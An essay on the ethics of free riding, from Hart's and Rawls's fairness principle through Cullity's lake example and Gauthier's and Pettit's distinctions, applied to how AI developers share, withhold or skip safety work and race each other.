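Experiments can show whom people condemn and how harshly. Moral philosophers ask whether a free rider does wrong and, if so, whether it is for a different reason than theft or violence is wrong. The common answer is that free riding is unfair when it is wrong, and Cullity regards this as fairly uncontroversial in *Public Goods and Fairness* (2008). Philosophers disagree about which free riders act unfairly and why.

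### The fairness argument

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the argument its modern form in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, he wrote, those who have kept the rules have a right that the people who benefited should keep them too. John Rawls took up the idea in 1964 as a duty of fair play, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called his revised version the principle of fairness. Applied to a subway passenger who doesn't buy a ticket, the argument runs like this:

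1. Other people bear the cost of a joint scheme, in this case by paying fares.
2. The scheme itself is just. (Rawls added this step.)
3. The passenger benefits from the scheme.
4. The passenger could pay a share of the cost but doesn't.
5. The benefit exists only because other people pay.
6. It is unfair to rely on others to carry a burden while exempting oneself from it without a good reason.
7. So the passenger acts unfairly.

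The argument doesn't depend on damage, so it applies even if the train was half empty and nobody noticed. In Hart's version, the passenger still wrongs the people who paid, because they have a right that others pay too.

Hart hoped the principle of fair play would explain why citizens should obey the law, and Rawls at first followed him. But nobody can easily refuse the benefits of a state. By 1971 Rawls had restricted the principle to people who voluntarily accept the benefits of an arrangement or take advantage of the opportunities it offers, and he treated the duty to obey the state as a separate matter.

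### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick objected to Hart's version in 1974 with an example about a public address system. Some neighbours set one up to entertain the neighbourhood, then insist that everyone take a turn as disc jockey. One resident has enjoyed the music and has a free afternoon, but refuses. He seems to meet every condition in Hart's argument, yet he doesn't seem to owe anyone an afternoon. In a cruder example, a group throws books into people's houses and demands payment. If merely receiving a benefit created an obligation, anyone could impose obligations on strangers by giving them things they hadn't asked for.

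A. John Simmons answered in 1979 that people owe a share only if they have accepted a benefit, not merely received it. The fare dodger accepts a benefit when she boards the train, but the neighbour merely receives the music, which reaches him whether he wants it or not.

This gives sensible verdicts on both. But street lighting, clean air and national defence also reach people who never asked for them, and if a debt requires acceptance, most people who benefit from them have accepted nothing and owe nothing. The principle of fairness would then apply to train rides and theatre seats, but hardly at all to the public goods that made free riding a famous problem.

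### The man who would not clean the lake

Cullity argues in *Moral Free Riding* (1995) that someone can act unfairly without having accepted anything. In his main example, pollution from fishing boats is hurting the catch on a lake. Everyone who fishes there agrees to stop polluting and help with the clean-up, except one man, who points out that he neither asked for the benefit nor tricked anybody into providing it. His own pollution may be too slight to affect the fish, and the clean-up makes the fish healthier but no more numerous, so he catches no more than before. Cullity still thinks he is acting unfairly.

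He contrasts this man with a householder who leaves his shoes outside overnight to protect a new carpet. Elves repair the shoes beautifully and send him a bill. Neither man asked for the benefit he received, but only the householder seems entitled to refuse to pay.

Cullity explains the difference by asking what would happen if people had to honour every demand of the same sort. If everyone had to pay for any unsolicited service that was worth its price, trade would become so inefficient that practically everybody would be poorer. But if everyone had to make a fair sacrifice to protect a shared livelihood, they would all gain. Nozick's disc jockeys fail this test just as the elves do, since few people would want to live where any enthusiast could demand their time.

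In its final form, Cullity's principle is that someone who benefits from a scheme and doesn't meet its requirements acts unfairly if three conditions hold:

- **The scheme leaves her better off, even after she pays her share.** A poor resident who doesn't care about spotless pavements can fairly refuse to pay for expensive cleaning, even if the cleaners charge a reasonable price.
- **Honouring all comparable demands would not make practically everyone worse off.**
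- **Her refusal is not a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.** The scheme may be bad, but she can't use this as an excuse if it isn't why she refuses. Gangsters can free ride on their own extortion racket, and are unfair to their associates when they do.

Cullity also argues that readers who see nothing wrong with the man on the lake should find him unfair for the same reason they find the fare dodger unfair. He asks what her choice to take the ride adds to the unfairness. Her intention to use the train adds nothing, because paying passengers intend that too. Nor does her intention to use it without paying, because she would seem equally unfair if she had boarded expecting a conductor to sell her a ticket and decided to keep her money only when none came. She may want a privilege that she could not rationally want everyone to have, but so does the man on the lake, who would lose his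 living if everyone polluted. She may be deceiving people, but a passenger who loudly announced that she wasn't going to pay would be just as unfair. The remaining explanation is that she depends on other people's payments for something worth paying for and refuses to pay, and this is equally true of him.

The argument weakens Simmons's position but doesn't refute it. Cullity accepts that two features may matter together even if neither matters alone, and taking the ride and not paying could be such a pair. The fare dodger could have avoided any debt by walking, whereas the man on the lake could avoid it only by giving up his fishing ground. People who care about not being bound by other people's projects will think this difference is important. So the case against not paying is strong when someone chooses to take the benefit, but more disputable when they can't avoid it.

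Even if the man on the lake is unfair, it doesn't follow that the others may force him to pay. Cullity argues that if they did, they would be free riding on the rule of law, because they would be claiming a right to enforce their own complaints while relying on everybody else to leave enforcement to the police.

### Thieves and promise-breakers

Many people would say that the fare dodger has stolen a ride. If every free rider violated somebody's property right in this way, there would be no need for a separate principle of fairness. Cullity replies that taking a benefit without permission is not always wrong. A bird-watcher who camps outside an orchard, for example, does nothing wrong by not buying the grower's fruit. We therefore need to know why fare dodging is objectionable before we can call it theft.

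A lighthouse shows more clearly how free riding differs from theft. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, quotes Paul Samuelson's remark that it costs society nothing to let one extra ship use the light. A captain who steers home by a light that other shipowners pay for leaves them with as much light as before. If he took some of the keeper's oil, that would be theft, because the keeper would have less. The keeper could demand the oil back, while the shipowners whose light he used could only ask him to pay his share.

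The boundary can shift, however. Samuelson imagined that lighthouse operators might use radar to spot nearby ships and charge them a toll. If the law gave the operators a right to this toll, a captain who slipped past the radar would violate that right as well as free ride on the owners who paid, although the light would be no dimmer.

Free riding differs from breach of promise too, because the man on the lake never promised anything. A villager might also promise to help build a fence against tigers, break his word and move away before the fence goes up. He has wronged the people who relied on him, but he hasn't taken a free ride because he gets nothing from the fence.

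Rawls thought that free riding and promise-breaking were more closely related. He argued that the principle of fairness explains why we should keep promises. On this view, promising is a joint practice that works because most people keep their word, so someone who breaks a promise free rides on the trust that others have built up. But this account leaves out the personal complaint of a friend left waiting at a restaurant, which doesn't depend on how much she has done to keep the practice of promising alive.

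### Parasites and foul dealers

David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, distinguished the free rider from the parasite, who shifts a cost onto somebody else. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) examines the rule he proposed to prohibit both. Under that rule, nobody may improve their own situation through interaction that leaves another person worse off than if the first person had not been there. Slavery is the standard example of parasitism, because the owner gains from having slaves, who would usually be much better off without him.

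Philip Pettit contrasted the free rider with what he called the foul dealer. His example, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, is a community of armed and violent people who would all be safer if everyone destroyed their weapons at an agreed time. If a foul dealer secretly keeps a gun, the rest are worse off than if nobody had disarmed. A free rider does less damage. The contributors would be better off if he joined in, but they are still better off than if nobody had contributed.

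Gauthier and Pettit therefore compare the contributors' situation with different alternatives. The example of the four firms with 10 units each, and the fifth that joins them later, shows how much the choice of alternative matters. The table gives what each of the other firms ends up with if they all pay into the common fund, except in the last column, where nobody pays.

| Firm in question | It pays | It isn't there | It refuses to pay | Nobody pays |
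|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth firm | 16 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Fifth firm | 20 | 16 | 16 | 10 |

Neither firm is a parasite under Gauthier's rule. Each gains from the others' payments, but the others are exactly as well off as they would be without it. So the rule, which Gauthier meant to stop freeloading, doesn't cover free riding on a good that an extra user doesn't diminish. A fare dodger on a half-empty train is likewise only a free rider, but at rush hour she is also a parasite, because she takes up space that a paying passenger needs.

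Comparing how people fare with how they would fare in someone's absence also gives odd results. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a region with two cruel slave owners, one crueller than the other. If the less cruel owner disappeared, the other would take over his slaves. They are therefore better off with him than without him, so under Gauthier's rule he hasn't worsened their situation. But he is plainly exploiting them, so the rule needs a better comparison before it can reliably identify parasites.

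By Pettit's comparison, a single firm that refuses to pay is a free rider, because the three that pay have 12 units each, more than the 10 they would have if nobody paid. But if a second firm refuses, the remaining two have only 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that games of this kind always have a level at which one more defector leaves the contributors worse off than if nobody cooperated, though Pettit had much worse behaviour in mind when he wrote about foul dealing. The second firm does the same thing as the first but causes enough damage to cross Pettit's line, so the difference between free riding and foul dealing is partly one of degree.

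Pettit also distinguishes free riders from foul dealers by motive. A free rider holds back because his contribution probably won't decide whether the good gets produced, whereas a foul dealer would hold back even if he knew his contribution would decide it. This distinction works for a good that needs a minimum number of contributors, but less well for the common fund, where every unit paid in adds to the total and a firm gains by refusing even when it knows that all the others have paid.

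### What a difference in kind means

Philosophers have debated a similar question about evil. Some hold that evil acts differ in kind from ordinary wrongs, others that they are just extremely wrong. Under a strict standard that Luke Russell set out in 2007, evil acts differ in kind only if they have some feature that ordinary wrongs lack entirely. He argued that plausible accounts of evil don't meet this standard. Great harm, for example, doesn't qualify because many ordinary wrongs also involve some harm.

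Todd Calder replied in 2013 that this standard is too demanding. In his view, two concepts differ in kind if they don't share all their essential properties. An evildoer must intend serious harm, but a liar or a reckless driver can do wrong without intending any. If so, no amount of ordinary wrongness is evil without that intention.

Free riding fails Russell's standard because other wrongs share its most distinctive feature, which is relying on others to carry a burden while escaping it. A queue-jumper, for example, relies on everybody else to wait, since pushing in would gain nothing if everyone did it. Under Calder's standard, free riding does differ in kind from theft. Free riding must involve a joint effort and a withheld share, while theft must involve something that belongs to another person, and neither is a larger amount of the other.

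However, Calder's standard is easy to meet. Stealing a bicycle and stealing a car don't share all their essential properties either, yet few people would call them different kinds of wrong. A better test would count only the properties that explain why an act is wrong. Under that test, the two thefts are the same kind of wrong, because both are wrong for the same reason. Free riding still differs from theft, because the thief violates an owner's right and the free rider treats contributors unfairly, and from assault, which is wrong mainly because it hurts someone.

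But by this test free riding belongs with other types of unfairness, such as favouritism or taking too large a slice of a shared cake. Cullity also treats it as one type of unfairness among several.

Some free riding isn't wrong. Suppose several companies agree to fix prices and one quietly undercuts the rest. It benefits from the high prices the others maintain without doing its part. If its managers did this because they objected to price-fixing, they did nothing wrong. If they did it for profit, they may have been unfair to their partners, but the partners were cheating their customers, who benefit from the undercutting.

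### A separate reason on a shared scale

Free riding can be wrong for its own reason and still be comparable with other wrongs. This view depends on distinguishing the ground of a wrong, the feature that makes it wrong, from its weight, which is how much that feature counts against other considerations. Breaking a promise and leaving someone to bleed are wrong on different grounds. But almost everyone agrees that we should break a lunch promise to take an injured stranger to hospital, so their weights must be comparable.

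Fairness can also be outweighed by other moral considerations and compared with them. A villager who skips the harvest to care for a dying parent, and then eats the village's bread, has a reason that outweighs the claim of the people who worked. If someone stranded without money can get home only by dodging a fare or stealing a stranger's purse, they should dodge the fare. We can make that comparison without assuming that fare dodging and theft are wrong for the same reason.

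On this view, the wrong can be more serious when someone withholds more, when the joint effort matters more, or when others sacrifice more. A wealthy person who evades a large tax bill does something worse than a teenager who dodges a fare, though both are unfair for the same reason. The view also fits the jump and then the slope in the Nottingham students' ratings, though other explanations are possible.

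The comparisons don't have to be precise. We can know that murder is far worse than dodging a fare without knowing how many dodged fares would be as bad as one murder, or whether any number would be.

### The case for counting only harm

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and some count only how much better or worse off people end up. Their strongest example is free riding that costs others nothing. Suppose a lighthouse costs £9,900 a year and 99 shipowners split the bill, paying £100 each. Another owner starts using the light. If she pays an equal share, she loses £99 and each of the others saves £1. Her payment doesn't produce any more light. It only moves £99 from her to the others, which probably does more harm than good if she is poorer than they are. If the charge would keep her ship away, everyone is at least as well off when she uses the light for free, so it is hard to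 see what could be wrong with her doing so.

These consequentialists would not approve of all free riding either. They would condemn the fifth firm for wasting 10 units, because it kept 10 that would have returned 20 to the group. They could also support punishing tax evaders, because taxpayers who see evasion go unpunished may stop paying. On this account, we feel that all free riding is unfair because that feeling usually protects useful joint efforts, and the feeling remains even in the rare cases where nothing is at stake.

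They can add that insisting on fairness can be wasteful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twenty volunteers for a job that needs ten. It would be fair for all twenty to turn up, but ten of them would waste their day.

Fairness also does little to explain what is wrong with the worst outcome, in which nobody contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a group could bring catastrophe on itself this way without any member having wronged another. Someone who judges by harm can at least object that everyone has ended up worse off.

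Defenders of fairness can reply by comparing two shipowners, one who can't pay for the light because he is bankrupt and one who can easily pay but refuses. The other owners pay the same extra amount in each case, so someone who counts only harm must treat the two alike. That person might say we blame the second owner because he is likely to shirk again. But if both are about to retire, neither will shirk again, and the second has still treated the others unfairly.

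Consequentialists can avoid this result by counting unfairness itself as a bad outcome. They can then agree that the second owner did something worse, but they have to give up the claim that only harm matters.

Pettit observes that even people who care only about overall welfare may free ride. Each may reason that one more contribution would take more from the total than it adds, and that it is best to leave the work to others. If they all reason this way, the shared good may never get made. Some writers think such people have simply miscalculated.

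These arguments don't refute a determined opponent, who can insist that the extra shipowner and the retiring one are both blameless. Cullity concedes that even fare dodging is not unfair on some conceptions of fairness, and he doesn't try to prove those conceptions wrong. But the opponent's position is hard to accept, because it implies that someone who can't pay and someone who won't differ only in what they might do next. The consequentialist is more persuasive about how serious the wrong is. If free riding leaves nobody worse off, it is unfair but probably not very bad.

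### What psychology can contribute

Drawing on the evolution of cooperation, several philosophers argue that groups whose members disapproved of free riding did better than groups whose members didn't, and conclude that the function of morality is to make mutually beneficial cooperation possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about this step. What helped our ancestors survive may not be what morality is for now, and the theory doesn't fit well with compassion for people who can't give anything back. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't tell us which forms of cooperation are good, since we can still ask whether companies should fix prices when doing so benefits all of them.

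The way people sort wrongdoers also cannot settle whether free riding is wrong for its own reason. Experiments are more useful when a philosopher makes a claim about what people are reacting to, as Cullity does. He says he aims to state what people who care about fairness object to in free riding. That is partly a claim about psychology, and the studies of opting out complicate it, because participants condemned even people who could not share in the benefit. Some of readers' disapproval of the man on the lake may therefore be a reaction to his refusal to help rather than to any unfair advantage.

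Experiments can also cast doubt on some judgements. The wording of the game changed the Nottingham students' ratings, and if wording doesn't matter morally, some of those ratings were mistaken. This gives us reason to be cautious about close calls like the man on the lake, but much less reason to doubt that the fare dodger is unfair.

Natural selection presumably shaped our aversion to harm as well as our sense of unfairness. A consequentialist who dismisses the sense of unfairness as a leftover from life in small foraging groups therefore needs to explain why they still trust the aversion to harm.

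## Which benefits developers draw from each other's safety work

A developer can free ride on safety work only if some of the benefit reaches companies that did not pay for the work. Economists call such a benefit a spillover. Some safety work spills over to every rival, some reaches only a few partners, and some stays inside the company that did it. A developer that neglects safety can also create a shared hazard, a risk that other developers and the public bear, because an accident at one company may hurt the rest.

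### A result that four firms could use

Suppose a safety result, such as a reliable test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon, costs 10 units to produce and is worth 6 to each of four firms. A firm that produces it alone and publishes it loses 4, while the other three each gain 6, so no firm will pay for it alone. If all four split the cost, each pays 2.5 and gains 3.5 overall.

This problem is a little easier to solve than the common fund problem, where a firm always did better by keeping its money. Half a test is useless, so one firm's payment can decide whether the result exists. Two firms could pay 5 each and gain a net 1 each, and neither could drop out without losing the result. But the other two would gain 6 each without paying, and every firm would rather be one of those, so all four may wait for someone else to start.

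### How the benefits spread

A published safety method is the clearest example of a public good, because any developer can read and use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, appeared as published research in 2017. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that firms have refined it extensively since then and that it remains central to the leading systems. A developer still needs staff and computing power to apply such a method, but doesn't have to discover it.

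Trout expects companies to underinvest mainly in exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and results that spread easily. They have more reason to fund small improvements to established techniques, which soon show up in their own products.

Companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 trial. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such tests can reveal dangerous behaviour that a developer's own staff would miss. Other companies benefit too if the two publish their findings.

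Information about threats usually circulates in a smaller group. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead found few public details about how the sharing works. Since the companies can exclude others, the information is a club good.

The industry's reputation benefits careful and careless developers alike. Customers often know more about an industry than about the safety of one company's product, so a careless developer can profit from trust that its rivals have earned. Trout thinks this matters more for business customers than for consumers, who can easily look up how often each chatbot makes things up. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realized that they were "hostages of each other" and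 set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

The most valuable benefit developers draw from each other's safety work may be a lower risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. A developer that lowers this risk cannot keep its rivals from benefiting.

Developers can also learn from watching others take risks. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market in order to free ride on their rivals' experiments. The late firm avoids the early one's mistakes without bearing the burden of discovering them.

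| What a developer produces | Who else benefits | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| A published method or test | Any developer able to use it | Public good |
| A threat report for partners | Those partners | Club good |
| Trust in the industry | Every developer | Public good |
| A lower risk of catastrophe | Every developer and the public | Public good |
| An unpublished method | The company's own customers | Club good with one member |

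### Work that developers keep to themselves

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from current and former staff of the leading developers. It expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

Companies may have commercial reasons not to publish their safety research. Business customers want safe and reliable models, so a company may prefer to be the only one with a good technique. It may also want a head start in case governments tighten the rules. A company that publishes a technique it finds too expensive to use invites criticism for not using it, and one that describes an unsolved danger may alarm the public.

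Other reasons for not sharing safety work are harder to object to. Writing up research takes time, and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety advances also make AI more capable, so sharing them could spread the abilities that worry people. Felstead adds that companies fear cooperating with competitors could break antitrust law, even when it would benefit the public.

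Staff accounts of how much safety work developers publish conflict. One former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while a researcher still working there said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A senior Anthropic researcher said staff there are generally free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The staff accounts come from a few people, and experiences may differ between teams.

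The post also describes a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

Secrecy can lead a firm to fund research that nobody would otherwise fund. Suppose one of the four firms keeps its result secret and uses it to win customers worth 5 from its rivals. The result is now worth 11 to that firm and costs 10, so the firm does the research. But its rivals lose the 5, so the four firms together spend 10 to gain 6. If the firm published the result, they would gain 24 for the same cost.

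### Safety that a supplier sells to its customers

Many companies build products on another company's model. Tsoy analyses this arrangement with the example of travel agencies whose chatbots run on one supplier's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

In the model, the supplier first decides how much safety training to do, and each agency then negotiates a fee. After that, the agencies choose how much extra training to do themselves and compete for customers. The supplier's training improves safety for every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

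The supplier may invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it gets half the gains in each negotiation, charges a flat subscription, and collects safety data whose value to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it collects a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone.

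That figure applies when the agencies also do some training of their own. Their products then end up just as safe, because each agency makes up the difference. The waste is that several companies each pay for work the supplier could have done once. If the agencies rely entirely on the supplier, its decision determines how safe their products are.

Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. Tsoy finds that they generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer agency takes customers from the others.

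Tsoy assumes one supplier, similar agencies and safety training that doesn't make the model less useful. The analysis also covers only everyday failures that companies can reduce with more data, not catastrophes.

### A test that one firm skips

Now suppose one of the four firms can save 5 by not running a safety test on its new model. Skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost 1,000 in total, so the expected loss is 10. Each of the four firms bears a fifth of this loss, or 2, and so does the public. By skipping the test, the firm gains 3 and everyone else loses 8 between them.

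If all four firms skip their tests, each saves 5 but loses 2 from each of the four risks, or 8 in total. Each firm ends up 3 worse off than if all had tested, and the public loses 8 and saves nothing.

Both examples are collective action problems, but only the firm that uses the shared result without paying is free riding. If two firms pay for the result, they gain 1 each, just as they would if the other two firms did not exist. A firm that skips its test leaves the others worse off than if it did not exist, so in Gauthier's terms it is a parasite. Skipping the test would also raise the chance of an accident by 1% even if no other firm had ever tested anything, whereas nobody can free ride on a result that nobody has paid for.

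A firm can free ride and impose a loss on others at the same time. If the other three firms keep their agreement to run tests, a fourth that doesn't test still benefits from the lower risk. It is free riding, like the factory owner who keeps polluting while the neighbours cut back. The loss it imposes on others is a separate wrong, and some of it falls on the public, who never joined the agreement.

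Writers on AI often use "free riding" both for benefiting from rivals' precautions and for putting the whole industry at risk. Trout calls it a "classic free-rider problem" when one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. The careless developer free rides while customers trust it because of its rivals' precautions, and it creates a shared hazard because an accident could destroy that trust for all of them.

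### Why competing developers might cut corners

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early analysis of this problem. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues argue that all three work less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators struggle to measure the risk.

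Competition weakens the incentives further. If one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same. They may all keep the same positions in the race but have more dangerous systems. This argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better, partly because they can free ride on the leader's research. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this.

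The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. It finds little evidence about how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

Askell and colleagues show that a company's willingness to cooperate depends on how much it trusts its rivals and on what it expects to gain or lose in each case. In the example of the skipped test, suppose a firm expects the other three either all to run their tests or all to skip them.

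| Cost to the firm | Others all test | Others all skip |
|---|---|---|
| It runs its test | 5 | 11 |
| It skips its test | 2 | 8 |

Skipping is cheaper by 3 whether or not the others test, so trusting them makes no difference. But customers may notice when one firm skips a test that its rivals have run. If the firm then loses sales worth 6, skipping costs 8 when the others test, while testing costs 5. If the others skip, skipping is still cheaper by 3. The firm should therefore run its test if it thinks the others are more likely than not to run theirs. Trust affects the firm's decision once outside pressure, here from customers, has reduced the reward for skipping.

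*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar in a model of two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate hazard levels, racing and moving slowly together are both stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The outcome can then depend on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress doesn't remove the risk of a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their technology.

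### How much of the race comes from shared risk

Gan distinguishes two reasons why developers might go too fast. Each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each wants a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives first. In Gan's model, three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI systems more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

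| Situation in the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three maximizes their joint gain | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

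Removing the prize for speed closes about 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If each company first counts all the danger its own research adds, removing the prize then closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. The shared hazard and the prize reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

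These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the prize so that the companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research. That choice guaranteed that the prize would explain much of the race. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average share of the race that the prize explains falls to 44%.

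Free riding doesn't cause the race in this model, and complete free riding on capability research would end it. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would publish late and keep some research private, which would restore part of the reward for speed. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, who aren't in the model.

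More safety work wouldn't stop the race either. Gan assumes each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If a rule raised that share to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the companies would also spend more on capability research, which would offset part of the benefit.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents another model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

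The two models differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may speed up. Under Gan's main assumptions, a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others, and a large one makes them slow down only partly.

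### What developers publish and spend

Outsiders mostly have to infer companies' safety spending from staff numbers and publications. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested, as a rough estimate, that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for papers with several institutions. Companies produced 1,272 papers, of which 255 (20%) concerned safety and reliability. Universities produced 3,140, of which 438 (14%) did. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment (making models behave as people intend), and published little about problems that appear after release.

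*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline may only reflect more posts about its products. Titles are also a poor guide to how much work went into the research, and a blog post on a company's front page is not comparable with a paper in an index.

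In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, and the other six received a D+ or lower. This grade also covers incident reports and positions on regulation, so it isn't a direct measure of shared research. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do.

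The grades show that contributions to safety are uneven enough for free riding to be possible. But the three companies with the best grades are also among the most successful, so the grades aren't evidence that contributing puts a developer at a disadvantage.

### When safety pays without cooperation

Much safety work benefits the company that does it. For example, Trout notes that businesses are reluctant to use AI for important tasks because models present false statements as fact. A company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. This kind of work also earns customers' trust and lets a supplier charge more for a safer model. This may partly explain why companies emphasize alignment and testing so heavily, since the same research makes their products more useful.

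Trout doubts that the argument extends to rare catastrophes. Preventing an accident that will probably never happen wins few customers, and a young company under pressure to grow may not survive long enough to benefit. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority. This suggests a shortfall, but we can't tell from such opinions whether spillovers are the cause.

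Even a true public good may not need many contributors. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. They have powerful countries in mind, but the idea also applies to companies. If the safety result in the first example were worth 12 to the largest firm instead of 6, that firm would gain 2 even after paying the whole cost of 10, so it would fund the result alone. The other three firms would gain 6 each without paying.

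However, the largest firm would pay only for work whose benefit to itself covered the cost. A second result might cost 20 and be worth 12 to the largest firm and 6 to each of the other three. The four firms would gain 30 in total, but none would pay for it alone. Leading companies also have to worry about competitors catching up. Askell and colleagues note that in a continuing technology race, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large, so leaders are least likely to supply safety alone when several developers are close together.

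## Which conduct by AI developers counts as free riding

Applying the experimental findings to AI developers is an inference. The castaways, gardeners and players whom participants judged were all individuals, mostly in groups of a few people, whereas AI developers are companies dealing with rivals rather than companions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people judge a company that free rides, or a developer that leaves safety work to others. Even Tormos and Nastina asked only about individual conduct such as fare dodging.

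### How people judge companies

In *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals*, Jago and Pfeffer (2018) compared how people judge the same acts by individuals and by businesses. In their first experiment, 735 adults in six countries and 129 students at an American university read about ten acts, such as polluting a stream or refusing to pay a contractor, and rated how unethical the offender was from 1 to 5. Some read that the offender was a person and others that it was a business. Both samples rated businesses as more unethical (3.92 against 3.72 among the adults, and 3.80 against 3.45 among the students).

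People seem to assume that a company does more harm than a person and has less excuse. In another experiment, 301 Americans read that either a man or an organization had used a pesticide that made some neighbours ill. They rated how unethical the conduct was, giving the organization 5.30 out of 7 and the man 3.66. The gap shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically reliable when they also read that only two people had been affected, or that a supplier had sent the wrong pesticide. Outsiders know little about what AI developers spend on safety, so they may make similarly unfavourable assumptions about them.

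Of the five acts tested, tax avoidance was the closest to free riding. The offender falsely claimed to have moved to another state and saved about $10,000. To the 200 people in the experiment, this seemed equally bad whether a person or a business did it, although a business seemed clearly worse than a person for badly installing a heater. This was one scenario in one experiment, and the same researchers found no such exception when they tested the same five acts with another 200 people.

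*Formal and Social Enforcement in Response to Individual Versus Corporate Transgressions* (2016) reports that people judged individuals more severely for intentional harm but criticized corporations more for negligence. If that holds for AI developers, the public may judge a company that free rides on purpose less harshly than a careless one. In Jago and Pfeffer's research, however, businesses committed many of their misdeeds on purpose and were still judged more harshly. Judgments also vary between people. Dolan (2025), reporting on a study for PsyPost, writes that those who prefer clear social hierarchies judge corporate wrongdoing less harshly, whatever their politics.

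Experiments involving AI mostly study whom people blame after an accident. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews several. In one, people who read about an AI system's moral violation saw more wrong in the system itself, but not in the organization or the programmers behind it. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. These findings don't transfer easily to free riding, which may leave nobody with an injury to complain about.

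### Five questions for each kind of conduct

By definition, an AI developer free rides if it benefits from a joint effort, could contribute to it, and holds back in order to gain at the contributors' expense. Asking whether the company has violated someone's property rights or broken a promise helps separate free riding from theft and breach of promise. A company's intent here means the reasons its managers act on, which outsiders know mainly from public statements.

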